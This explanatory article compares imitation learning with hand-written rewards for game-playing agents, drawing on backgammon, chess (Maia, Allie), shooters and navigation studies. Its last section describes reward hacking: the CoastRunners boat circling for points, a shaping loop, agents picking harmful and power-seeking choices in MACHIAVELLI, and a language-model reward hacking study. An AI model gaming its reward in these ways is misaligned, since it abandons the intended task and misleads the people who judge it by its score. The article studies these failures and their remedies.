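# Imitating human players or optimising a hand-written reward: how to build game-playing AI that behaves as people expect

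## What are the two ways to train a game-playing agent?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses actions in a game, usually as an opponent or team-mate for people. Developers can train an agent in two main ways instead of scripting it. In imitation learning, they record people playing and train the agent to copy what those people did. In reinforcement learning, they write a scoring formula, which covers only what they thought to include, and the agent learns by trial and error which ways of playing score highest.

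A developer could train a goalkeeper for a football video game in two ways. One is to record a few hundred people playing in goal and train the program to predict what they did at each moment. The other is to award a point for every save and let the program face simulated strikers until it concedes as little as possible. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method for a game published by Electronic Arts (EA).

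The *state* is the information that the agent receives about the game at one moment. EA's goalkeeper receives about 110 numbers, including the relative position of the ball and the velocities of the five opponents nearest the goal. An *action* is what the agent does next. The goalkeeper's action consists of three numbers, two for where to move and one for how fast. A *policy*, written π, is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting, and it is hand-written if a designer wrote the formula for it. A *demonstration* is a recording of what a person saw and did while playing, stored as pairs of state and action.

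### What each method maximises

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the recorded pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on as worked examples, and searches for the policy that maximises

Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

That is, the policy should give as much probability as possible to whatever the person did in every recorded situation. The logarithm heavily penalises a policy that nearly rules out something people sometimes do. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 80%, that pair adds −0.22 to the sum; if it gave 1%, the pair adds −4.6. The sum contains no term for saves or victories, so if the recorded players dive too early, the best policy by this standard does too. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and the demonstration therefore shows the correct action.

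Reinforcement learning searches instead for the policy that maximises

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over everything that chance and the other players might do. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy should collect as many points as it can on average, with some preference for early ones. Sestini and colleagues set γ at 0.997, so a save 300 decisions away counts about 41% as much as an immediate one. The formula has no term for how a person would have made the save. A keeper that twitches on its way to the ball gets the same reward as one that moves smoothly, unless the designer added a penalty for twitching.

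Behaviour cloning also needs recordings of play, while reinforcement learning needs a game that the agent can play over and over. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for an open-world shooter at EA from about five minutes of demonstrations, after using a first copy of the agent to generate 5 to 20 times as much play. They compared this with OpenAI's bot for one-on-one matches of the strategy game Dota 2, which practised for roughly 300 years of game time per day. The two agents had very different aims, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap overstates how much behaviour cloning reduces the play needed to train a champion-level agent.

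To say how closely an agent copies people, researchers need a distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a person's policy p and an agent's policy π in one state, it is

KL(p‖π) = Σₐ p(a) log [ p(a) / π(a) ]

Suppose a striker breaks through alone and the keeper can either rush out, which people do 80% of the time, or stay on the line, which they do 20% of the time. An agent that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. An agent that rushes out 99% of the time has a divergence of about 0.43. Its most common action is the same as people's, but its divergence is higher because it almost never stays on the line. A perfect copy scores zero, and an agent that never stays on the line scores infinity. The order of the two policies also matters, since swapping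 them changes the first agent's divergence from 0.19 to 0.22.

Behaviour cloning minimises this KL divergence. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) shows that the policy with the smallest average KL divergence from the expert over the recorded states is also the one with the largest average log-probability for the recorded actions. This is because the part of the formula containing only p, the expert's distribution, doesn't depend on what the agent does.

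More recordings help the clone play like the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound on the squared distance between the clone's play and the expert's, and this bound is inversely proportional to the number of recorded games. The proof assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, warns that a low error on the recordings does not guarantee success in use, because each action changes the situations that come next.

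### Two backgammon programs

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built a backgammon program by each method around 1990. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers round a board, hitting and blocking each other on the way. The game suits the comparison because its rules define who has won, so a designer can write a reward for winning in one line.

The first program, Neurogammon, learned from expert moves. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* explains that Tesauro recorded an expert's moves instead of asking for scores because a position offers about twenty legal moves, most of them bad, and experts do not think of each as having a number. Tesauro played 400 games against himself and trained networks to rate the position he chose above each alternative. This method ranks positions instead of summing log-probabilities as above, but it serves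 the same purpose. The networks won 64% of their games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, and 42% against Tesauro. Neurogammon later won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that it was the first learning program to win a tournament.

TD-Gammon learned by self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Its network takes a board position and estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, the program runs the network on the position that each legal move would produce and plays the one with the best estimate. The only reward arrives when the game is over, fifty or sixty moves after the opening, and the difficulty is to work out which of those moves deserve the credit. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the solution.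 After each move, training adjusts the network's weights w by

α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where Yₜ is the estimate at move t and ∇Yₖ is the change in weights that would raise the estimate at move k. If White's chances look better after a move than before it, the adjustment raises the earlier estimates a little as well. The number α keeps each step small, and λ makes the correction fade for older positions. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won works its way back to the opening.

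The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned the basic tactics of hitting the opponent's checkers, not leaving its own exposed, and building blocking points.

In 1992 Tesauro compared the two methods on identical networks that received only the board position as input. One network trained on more than 15,000 positions that he had labelled with his preferred move. The other learned by playing up to 200,000 games against itself. The self-taught network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, while the expert-trained one won 59.4%. Over 10,000 games against each other, the self-taught network won 55% to 45%. The Gammontool results may overstate the self-taught network's advantage, because Gammontool's own code finished every game once it became a pure race, which was that network's weakest phase.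 The expert labels also came from only one person. The comparison is still cleaner than most because the networks and inputs were the same.

Adding the hand-designed board features from Neurogammon made the self-taught network much stronger. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that it won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. It also won 13 of 31 games against Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion. A later version, TD-Gammon 2.1, lost a 40-game session to Robertie by one point.

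TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For thirty years experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", moving one checker to a useful point where the opponent may well hit it. An agent that faithfully imitated the experts of 1990 would have done the same. TD-Gammon's analysis, published in 1992, rated the slot below a quieter move with the back checkers. A few top players tried the alternative and won with it, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

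### Four meanings of "as people expect"

Tesauro's programs were meant to win, but a game publisher wants something harder to define. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) consider it relatively easy to train agents with superhuman performance and much harder to train authentic ones that fit the designers' vision of the game. Part of the difficulty is that "behaves as people expect" can mean at least four things, and an agent can meet one of these expectations without meeting another.

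Behaving as people expect can mean choosing the move that a person would choose. Tesauro's expert-trained network did this better than the self-taught one, agreeing with his own choices more often on a set of 500 test positions, but it lost the match between the two. Tesauro wanted a strong player, and the expert-trained network's training objective had no term for winning.

Whether an agent looks human to an observer depends on its timing and movement as much as on its choices. An opponent in a shooter may pick the same target a person would but aim at it within a few milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues note that players can find such reaction speeds unfair rather than challenging. Early versions of EA's goalkeeper outperformed the hand-coded keeper but moved too jerkily to be believable.

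An agent may also need to be a partner people can work with. Suppose that half of the recorded goalkeepers roll the ball out to the left back and half to the right back. A good clone does each half the time. Every throw is one a person would make, but the defenders don't know where to stand. They need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if everyone on the team uses it. Zhao and colleagues found that a partner can shape an agent's role even when the reward stays fixed. In a two-against-two ball game, an agent trained beside a weak scripted player became the main attacker and scored 54% of all goals. A second agent, trained under the same reward beside that attacker, turned to defending and scored 26%. All of these partners were programs, so the result doesn't show how either agent would suit a person.

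Finally, people expect an agent to respect the intent of a task, including its unstated parts. The reward in that ball game was 1 point for a goal and 0.8 for winning the ball, with matching penalties. Under a different training algorithm, the agent took the ball and wandered in its own half until time ran out, because the scripted opponents never chased it there. A spectator who saw ten seconds of this might take it for a cautious human player. Zhao and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the algorithm settling on a poor strategy. That is fair, but the reward they list also has no penalty for running down the clock.

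### Between the two methods

In *Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*, Ingram, van Alten and colleagues (2023) sort research on human-like agents into reward-centric and data-centric work. This division is useful, though the two groups are better seen as the ends of a range, since a developer can also learn the reward itself from people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's demonstrations, then trains an agent to maximise it. However, as Ingram and colleagues point out, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

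Systems that rely mainly on one method usually borrow something from the other. TD-Gammon was never trained to copy human moves, but its strongest versions used board features that Tesauro had designed by hand. EA's goalkeeper agent learned from a reward that a professional goalkeeper helped to write. Sestini and colleagues expect data from human matches to bring further advantages, but they do not yet know how to separate the recordings of different types of player or how best to learn from them.

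## How is human-like play measured, and which agents come closest?

Tesauro compared his backgammon networks partly by counting how often each one chose his own move in 500 test positions. Researchers now call this move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which the agent's top choice is the move the person played. It suits chess, where each move is a separate choice from a short list and a single website had recorded over a billion games by 2020. In games with continuous movement, researchers more often compare statistics from whole matches or ask people to judge video clips.

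### What the measures count

Move-matching accuracy is the share of recorded positions in which the move the agent considers most probable is the one the person played. It ignores how close a miss was. An agent that gave the person's move a 40% chance and another move 45% gets the same zero for that position as an agent that gave the person's move no chance. Accuracy also scores each move separately. Van Ham (2025) points out in *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* that two players can choose different moves in pursuit of the same strategy, or the same move in pursuit of different ones.

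Perplexity uses the probability that the agent gave to each move people actually played:

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) )

Behaviour cloning maximises this sum, so a lower perplexity means a better clone. A perplexity of 4 means that the agent was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

KL divergence compares the whole set of probabilities, but it becomes infinite as soon as an agent rules out something that people sometimes do. Many researchers therefore use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each side with the average of the two, M = (p + π)/2:

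JS(p, π) = ½ KL(p‖M) + ½ KL(π‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A goalkeeper agent that always rushes out, where people do so 80% of the time, scores about 0.11. It is harder to estimate p, the distribution of human actions in a given state, because few people face exactly the same state. Researchers usually pool many states and compare, for example, how many shots people and agents fire per round, but an agent can match that distribution and still fire at the wrong moments.

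In a Turing test, judges try to pick out the human. In the paired version, a judge watches a person and an agent side by side, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the single version, the judge labels one clip at a time. Both versions measure how an agent looks to a spectator, usually over a few seconds, and the verdict depends partly on what the judge believes about computers. Van Ham adds that the tests are costly to repeat for each new version of an agent, and that a verdict does not show which part of the behaviour led to it.

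Judges can also compare agents with each other. A rating formula then turns many such choices into a ranking, as the Elo system does for chess results. Under Elo, a player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, or about 76% for a gap of 200. If a "win" means that a judge found one agent more human-like, the same formula ranks agents by human-likeness. However, the ranking is only relative. The best agent in a poor field may still look nothing like a person, unless recordings of people are among the entries.

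### Weakened chess engines

Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2005, which makes them less enjoyable to play against. Websites therefore weaken them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an engine limited in this way plays like a weaker person.

The test games came from Lichess, a free chess website, and were sorted into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each band had 10,000 games in which both players belonged to the band. The test excluded the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per band. A good imitation of 1300-rated players should match their moves more often than those of weaker or stronger players.

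The first candidate was Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, in 15 versions that searched from 1 to 15 levels deep. The second was Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by self-play. Stopping Leela's training early makes it weaker, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight snapshots of very different strength. The third was their own program, Maia, which uses the same type of network as AlphaZero but learns from human games instead of self-play. They trained nine Maia networks, one for each band, on 12 million games each.

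| Program | Version | Highest accuracy | Band where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela | weakest snapshot shown | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela | middling snapshot | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela | strongest snapshot | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia | trained on 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia | trained on 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
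| Maia | trained on 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version did better on stronger players. The deepest search was the best predictor even of weak players' moves, although it plays much better than they do. The versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 had nearly identical accuracy despite clear differences in strength. Making Stockfish weaker therefore does not make it play more like a weaker person. A plausible reason is that a depth-limited search checks every reply within its limit and nothing beyond it, while a weak human player may overlook a threat one move away and still have a long-term plan.

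Stopping Leela's training early did not make it imitate players of a particular skill level either. Commentators had described AlphaZero's style as more human, and the strongest Leela snapshot did match more human moves than any version of Stockfish, but its accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings. The middling snapshot matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

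Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and this equalled the best result of any engine. Each network was most accurate at or near the rating band it had learned from. Maia chooses its moves without searching ahead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search, a technique that makes engines stronger, Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Showing the network the previous six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points.

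Any two Maia networks chose the same move 65% to 79% of the time, more often than any of them matched an engine. By this measure, players rated 1100 and 1900 play more like each other than like any of the engines tested.

### From Maia to Maia-3

Nine separate networks can contradict one another: they might predict that 1300-rated players find the right move, 1400-rated players miss it and 1500-rated players find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine with a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Averaged over three broad skill groups, it matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07, so the typical probability given to the played move rose from about 21% to 25%.

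The larger change was in what Tang and colleagues call coherence. With Maia-2, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia networks. That matters for a teaching program, which needs a realistic model of how people improve, but it made little difference to casual opponents. When Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players to one program or the other, players asked Maia-2 for a rematch 41.2% of the time and Maia 40.3%.

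Playing chess like a person involves more than choosing moves. People answer an obvious capture at once, stop to think in difficult positions, and resign when they are clearly lost. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program, Allie, to predict moves, thinking times and resignations from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie works like a language model with moves in place of words. It treats resignation as another move it can predict, and a separate output estimates how many seconds a person would spend on a move.

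Allie can also use that estimate to search further ahead where a person would think for longer. Zhang and colleagues collected 7,483 games between 2,412 people and several versions of Allie and Maia. The version with adaptive search came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength on average, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 57%. This is impressive for opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, but it measures whether games are even, which a weakened Stockfish can also achieve.

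Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022, with roughly equal numbers of games from each rating band. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-3 on the same positions in *Chessformer*, so the results can be compared directly. Maia-3's network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how squares relate to one another through the ways pieces move.

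| System | Main training data | Accuracy on the shared test set |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | Lichess games rated 1100–1999 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Lichess games at rapid speed | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | general text | 53.7% |
| Allie | Lichess blitz games | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | Lichess blitz games | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Lichess blitz games | 57.1% |

Maia-3 gains 5.5 percentage points on the original Maia. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older systems, since Maia-2 trained on slower games and Maia has no network for players above the 1900 band. Maia-3's lead over Allie is easier to interpret because both learned from blitz games across the whole range of skill. Much of that lead comes from a better network design, since a version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, close to Allie with 355 million.

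A player's recent moves help to predict the next one, even when the current position is known, because people follow plans and those moves help to reveal them. Tang and colleagues had left earlier moves out of Maia-2 because they considered the effect small. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when Maia-3 also received the seven previous positions, but did not rise significantly further with 31.

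### Why no agent can match every move

Suppose that in some position 50% of players at a given rating choose one move, 30% choose a second and 20% a third. No agent can match more than half of them. Over many positions, the highest possible accuracy is the average of

maxₐ p(a | s)

where p(a|s) is the share of people who would choose move a in situation s. Knowing exactly who is playing would raise this ceiling, but not to 100%. As Tang and colleagues note, the same player does not always make the same decision in the same position. The height of the ceiling is hard to measure, because most positions after the opening occur in only one recorded game. Maia-3's 57.1% may be close to it or well below.

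In the same example, accuracy favours the less human-like agent. An agent that plays the three moves exactly as often as people do has a KL divergence of zero, but it will match them in only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of cases. An agent that always plays the most popular move will match them in 50% of cases, even though it is more predictable than people are and its KL divergence is infinite. When the basic version of Allie played on Lichess, it drew its moves at random from its predicted probabilities instead of always playing the most likely one.

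The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Adaptation alone raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a search of 100 simulations per move then lowered it to 26.3%.

As a second measure, they reduced every move to a point on a two-dimensional map of board changes, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid, and compared how often the player's moves and the model's moves fell into each square. On this measure the search helped, lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. The average divergence between separate sets of games by the same player was 0.046, about half that of the model with search.

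Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that the search and the mapping may have smoothed the distribution without capturing more of anyone's style. The caution is reasonable because a grid of 225 squares groups many different moves together, so a model could match the proportion of moves in each square while playing the wrong move in most positions.

### What judges notice in 3D games

In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues showed each judge six pairs of clips from a team combat game. In each pair, a person controlled the character in one clip and an agent controlled it in the other, and both ran to the same target. The judges chose the clip that looked more like human navigation, gave a reason, and rated how certain they were.

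None of the three agents in the study learned from human play. Two learned from a reward for reaching the target quickly. Milani and colleagues saw these two swing the camera wildly, often hit walls and move slowly for stretches, so they gave the third agent a penalty for each fault and allowed it finer turns. All three learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill cannot explain the judges' choices.

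Fifty judges assessed each of the first two agents, and the median judge correctly identified the human in five of six pairs. Ninety-two judges assessed the third agent, which was trained without human data, and the median judge was right in three of six pairs, no better than guessing.

The judges most often mentioned how smooth and purposeful the movement seemed, and whether the character responded to its surroundings. They disagreed about smoothness, which accurate judges more often associated with humans and inaccurate judges more often with machines. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since judges felt about as certain of their choices when they faced the third agent as when they faced one of the two that failed.

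The result has limits beyond the short clips. All judges in a given comparison saw the same six pairs, so the third agent's success is based on six clips of it. The question was also ambiguous. It asked how a human would navigate in the real world. In a sample of 53 answers, however, 11 clearly referred to how people play video games, only 2 clearly referred to how they move in real life, and the rest were unclear. The judges also could not interact with the agent, for instance by blocking its path.

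In *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) tested an imitator on more of a game. They built a two-against-two shooter modelled on Riot Games' VALORANT, in which attackers try to plant a bomb and defenders try to stop them. The team used behaviour cloning to train six networks of different sizes on 48.6 hours of play from 28 people. Each network then played against itself for hours so the team could compare its matches with the human ones.

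The most human-like network overall had about 15 million parameters, neither the smallest nor the largest. When attacking, it closely matched people in kills per round (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.002) and shots per round (0.008). It was far off in average speed (0.545), because the bots tended to move faster than people. Averaging these statistics into a single score would have hidden the difference in speed.

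Twenty experienced players then labelled 32 clips of 15 seconds each, half showing people and half showing bots. They called the human clips human 60% of the time and the bot clips human 30% of the time. Justesen and colleagues find it promising that bots fooled viewers in nearly a third of cases, but viewers were right about two-thirds of the time when "I don't know" answers are excluded. A perfect imitator would be called human 60% of the time, as the real people were, and the bots reached half of that.

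Milani and colleagues tested running to a target, while the bots in the shooter also had to aim, fight, use special abilities and work with a partner. This gave viewers of the shooter many more chances to notice something odd, so we can't conclude from these two studies that a careful reward produces more human-like agents than imitation.

### Behaviour over whole matches

An agent can predict a player's next button press well and still play matches differently from people. Sharma, Davidson and colleagues looked for such differences in Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four Xbox combat game, in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024). They analysed about 100,000 human games and used behaviour cloning to train an agent on 7,907 hours of recorded play. The agent predicted the player's controller inputs from the last 128 screen images.

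One study compared an agent with human players by the choices they made in defined situations, rather than by their button presses. For example, when an enemy with more than half its health left is nearby, a player can attack or run away, and the study counted how often people and the agent did each. All the people ran more often than they fought, though some were much more aggressive than others. The agent almost always ran. People playing one common character spent about 56% of their time playing alongside allies, and with every character they spent more time with allies than alone. The agent played alone about 70% of the time.

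Some of this contrast comes from the design of the comparison, which set 123 people, each averaged over at least three games, against one-minute runs of a single network. The network had no information about whose style to copy, so its uniformity is not surprising. Sharma and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept, and it had not finished one pass through its training data. The gap in teamwork is harder to explain in these ways, because the people in the recordings played mostly with allies.

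Fixing such statistics may not be enough to convince a human opponent. Van Ham built a turn-based strategy game with three computer opponents, one scripted and two trained by reinforcement learning without any human data. Van Ham scored every game for aggressiveness, management of defences and resources, and exploration of the map. He then measured how far each computer opponent's scores were from those of human players, adjusting for how much people normally vary. The distance was 3.0 for the scripted opponent, and 0.6 and 0.9 for the two learned ones.

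Twenty-seven people each played three games against one of the opponents and rated how human-like it was. The learned opponents played more like people, but the ratings had no detectable relation to how closely an opponent's play style matched that of people. Opponents seemed more human when they seemed intelligent and fair, and these two impressions together accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Perceived fairness was related to how often an opponent attacked. People took 78% of their opportunities to attack, while the scripted opponent took 91%, and every opponent that players rated as unfair attacked more often than the average person.

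With about nine people per opponent, the study could easily have missed a modest link between play style and believability. The learned opponents also lost around 80% of their games, which may have made them seem unintelligent whatever their style. Even so, the result gives designers reason to doubt that players will notice when an agent has been tuned until its statistics look right.

Which agents come closest to human play therefore depends on the measure. Maia-3 is the best predictor of human moves in chess, but its 57.1% accuracy doesn't measure how long it thinks or whether an opponent would take it for a person. The agent that passed for human in a navigation clip might be bad at predicting where a particular player would turn next, and neither ability would show that people could rely on it as a team-mate. In work on racing, Minecraft and Diplomacy, "human-like" may refer to yet another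 measure.

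## What does a hand-written reward leave out?

Milani and colleagues wrote a penalty for each fault they saw in their first two navigation agents. This works for faults that someone sees. It is much harder to write a penalty for behaviour that no person has ever produced, and an agent that practises for millions of games has many chances to discover such behaviour.

### Why a sensible reward can fail once an agent maximises it

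Designers usually check a reward by seeing whether good matches score higher than bad ones in ordinary play. But suppose one in 10,000 ways of playing scores very highly for a reason the designer would object to. Someone who watches 100 randomly chosen games has a 99% chance of seeing none of these, while a program that tries 100,000 ways at random and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly choose one of them. Reinforcement learning is more efficient than random search because it repeats and refines whatever has scored well so far, so an agent that exploits a loophole once by accident may learn to do it every time. Researchers call scoring highly on the written reward in a way its designer did not intend "reward hacking".

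*The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) analyses the same problem for rewards learned from data. Such a reward can be accurate on the data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning it achieves much less of what people wanted than the best policy would. The main cause is distribution shift, which occurs when the agent improves and reaches situations unlike those in which anyone checked the reward. Checking is still worthwhile, because a low enough error guarantees low regret. The proof concerns learned rewards, but a designer who tests a hand-written formula on recorded matches faces the same shift.

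Agents do not find every loophole, though. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking emerges. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing the behaviour through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to another. A loophole does no harm if the agent never comes across it in training, but a designer can't count on the agent missing it.

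### Missing concerns, proxies and bonuses

A hand-written reward sometimes has no term for something people care about, such as how smoothly a goalkeeper moves. For some tasks, such as building an attractive house in Minecraft, it is hard to write a reward at all.

Text adventures make it easier to see which concerns a reward leaves out, because they spell out every choice. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The games give points for achievements, and the researchers used a language model to label which choices hurt other characters, broke ethical rules such as those against lying and stealing, or gained power. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect points did worse on all three counts than an agent that chose at random. Since both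 agents faced games with many harmful options, the number of those options doesn't explain the difference. The trained agent picked them more often than chance, presumably because they helped it score. Fiction may reward ruthlessness unusually often, so we can't infer from this result how often harm would raise the score in other games.

In other cases the designer has a goal in mind but rewards a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies that goal. Points in a racing game are a proxy for racing well, as long as the only way to get many points is to race.

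Designers add a shaping bonus, an extra reward for intermediate progress, when the real reward comes so rarely that the agent would hardly ever learn from it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. The agent learned to ride in a loop instead, because it collected the bonus each time it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away.

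These problems can look the same on screen but need different fixes. When the reward omits something the designers care about, they need to add a term for it. The cyclist's designers already had the right goal and needed only a bonus that the agent could not collect repeatedly.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known example of reward hacking in a game comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

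The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

That percentage is not a fair measure of skill, since the people were presumably trying to win a race. More importantly, OpenAI found that the loop earns more points than anyone can score by completing the course normally. A benchmark based only on scores would therefore rank this agent above even a perfect racer, although the agent never finishes the course.

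DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of a badly chosen shaping reward. This does not quite match OpenAI's account, in which the game itself awarded points for hitting targets, and those points were not a bonus added to a reward for finishing. The score is better described as a proxy for finishing the race that the agent could increase without finishing. This matters because the standard fix for shaping bonuses would not have helped.

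OpenAI suggests learning from demonstrations as one remedy. Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course, so an agent that copied them would try too. This is a strong argument for imitation here, because nobody had thought to write that goal into the reward. OpenAI also thinks a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's play might have stopped the boat from circling.

### When circling pays more than finishing

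Adding a large reward for finishing can also fail. Suppose a race takes 200 decisions and the winner gets 50 points at the finish line. A target on the course is worth 1 point and reappears every 10 decisions. The boat can either finish or circle the target, and there are no other points. If the game stops after 200 decisions, circling earns 20 points and finishing earns 50, so a designer who compares these totals will conclude that the boat should race.

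The agent, however, maximises discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, the 50 points for finishing are worth 50 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or 6.7, at the start of the race. The points for circling begin to arrive after only 10 decisions and are worth

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 8.2

So the agent circles. If the game has no time limit, circling is worth even more.

| Discount factor γ | Finishing | Circling for 200 decisions | Circling for ever |
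|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.997 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 32.8 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 50 | 20 | unlimited |

With the goalkeeper's discount factor of 0.997, the boat finishes if there is a time limit and circles otherwise. Discounting and the length of the game can therefore change which behaviour is best, even when the designer leaves the points unchanged. Knox lists discounting as a separate source of misalignment in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

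The designer could raise the reward for finishing. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, that reward would need to exceed about 71 points. On a course twice as long, it would need to exceed about 527, so a reward that works on one track may be too small for a longer one.

### Bonuses that an agent cannot farm

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the finish. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

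F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its usual reward. The theorem states that this never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. It also has a converse. A bonus of any other form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about how the game works.

The proof of the first part is short. Add up the bonuses over a game that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one:

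Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a game that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) tends to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a game that ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. In both cases, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

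In the boat race, suppose the target no longer gives points and the potential is minus the distance to the finish, with the start 20 units away. The discounted bonuses then add up to 20 points whether the boat finishes or circles forever. The bonus gives the agent useful feedback while it learns, but only the 50 points for finishing can make one policy better than the other.

The theorem would have helped the cyclist too, because a potential based on distance penalises riding away from the goal as much as it rewards riding towards it, apart from the adjustment for discounting. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that are not derived from a potential, and explain how to build potentials from distances or subgoals.

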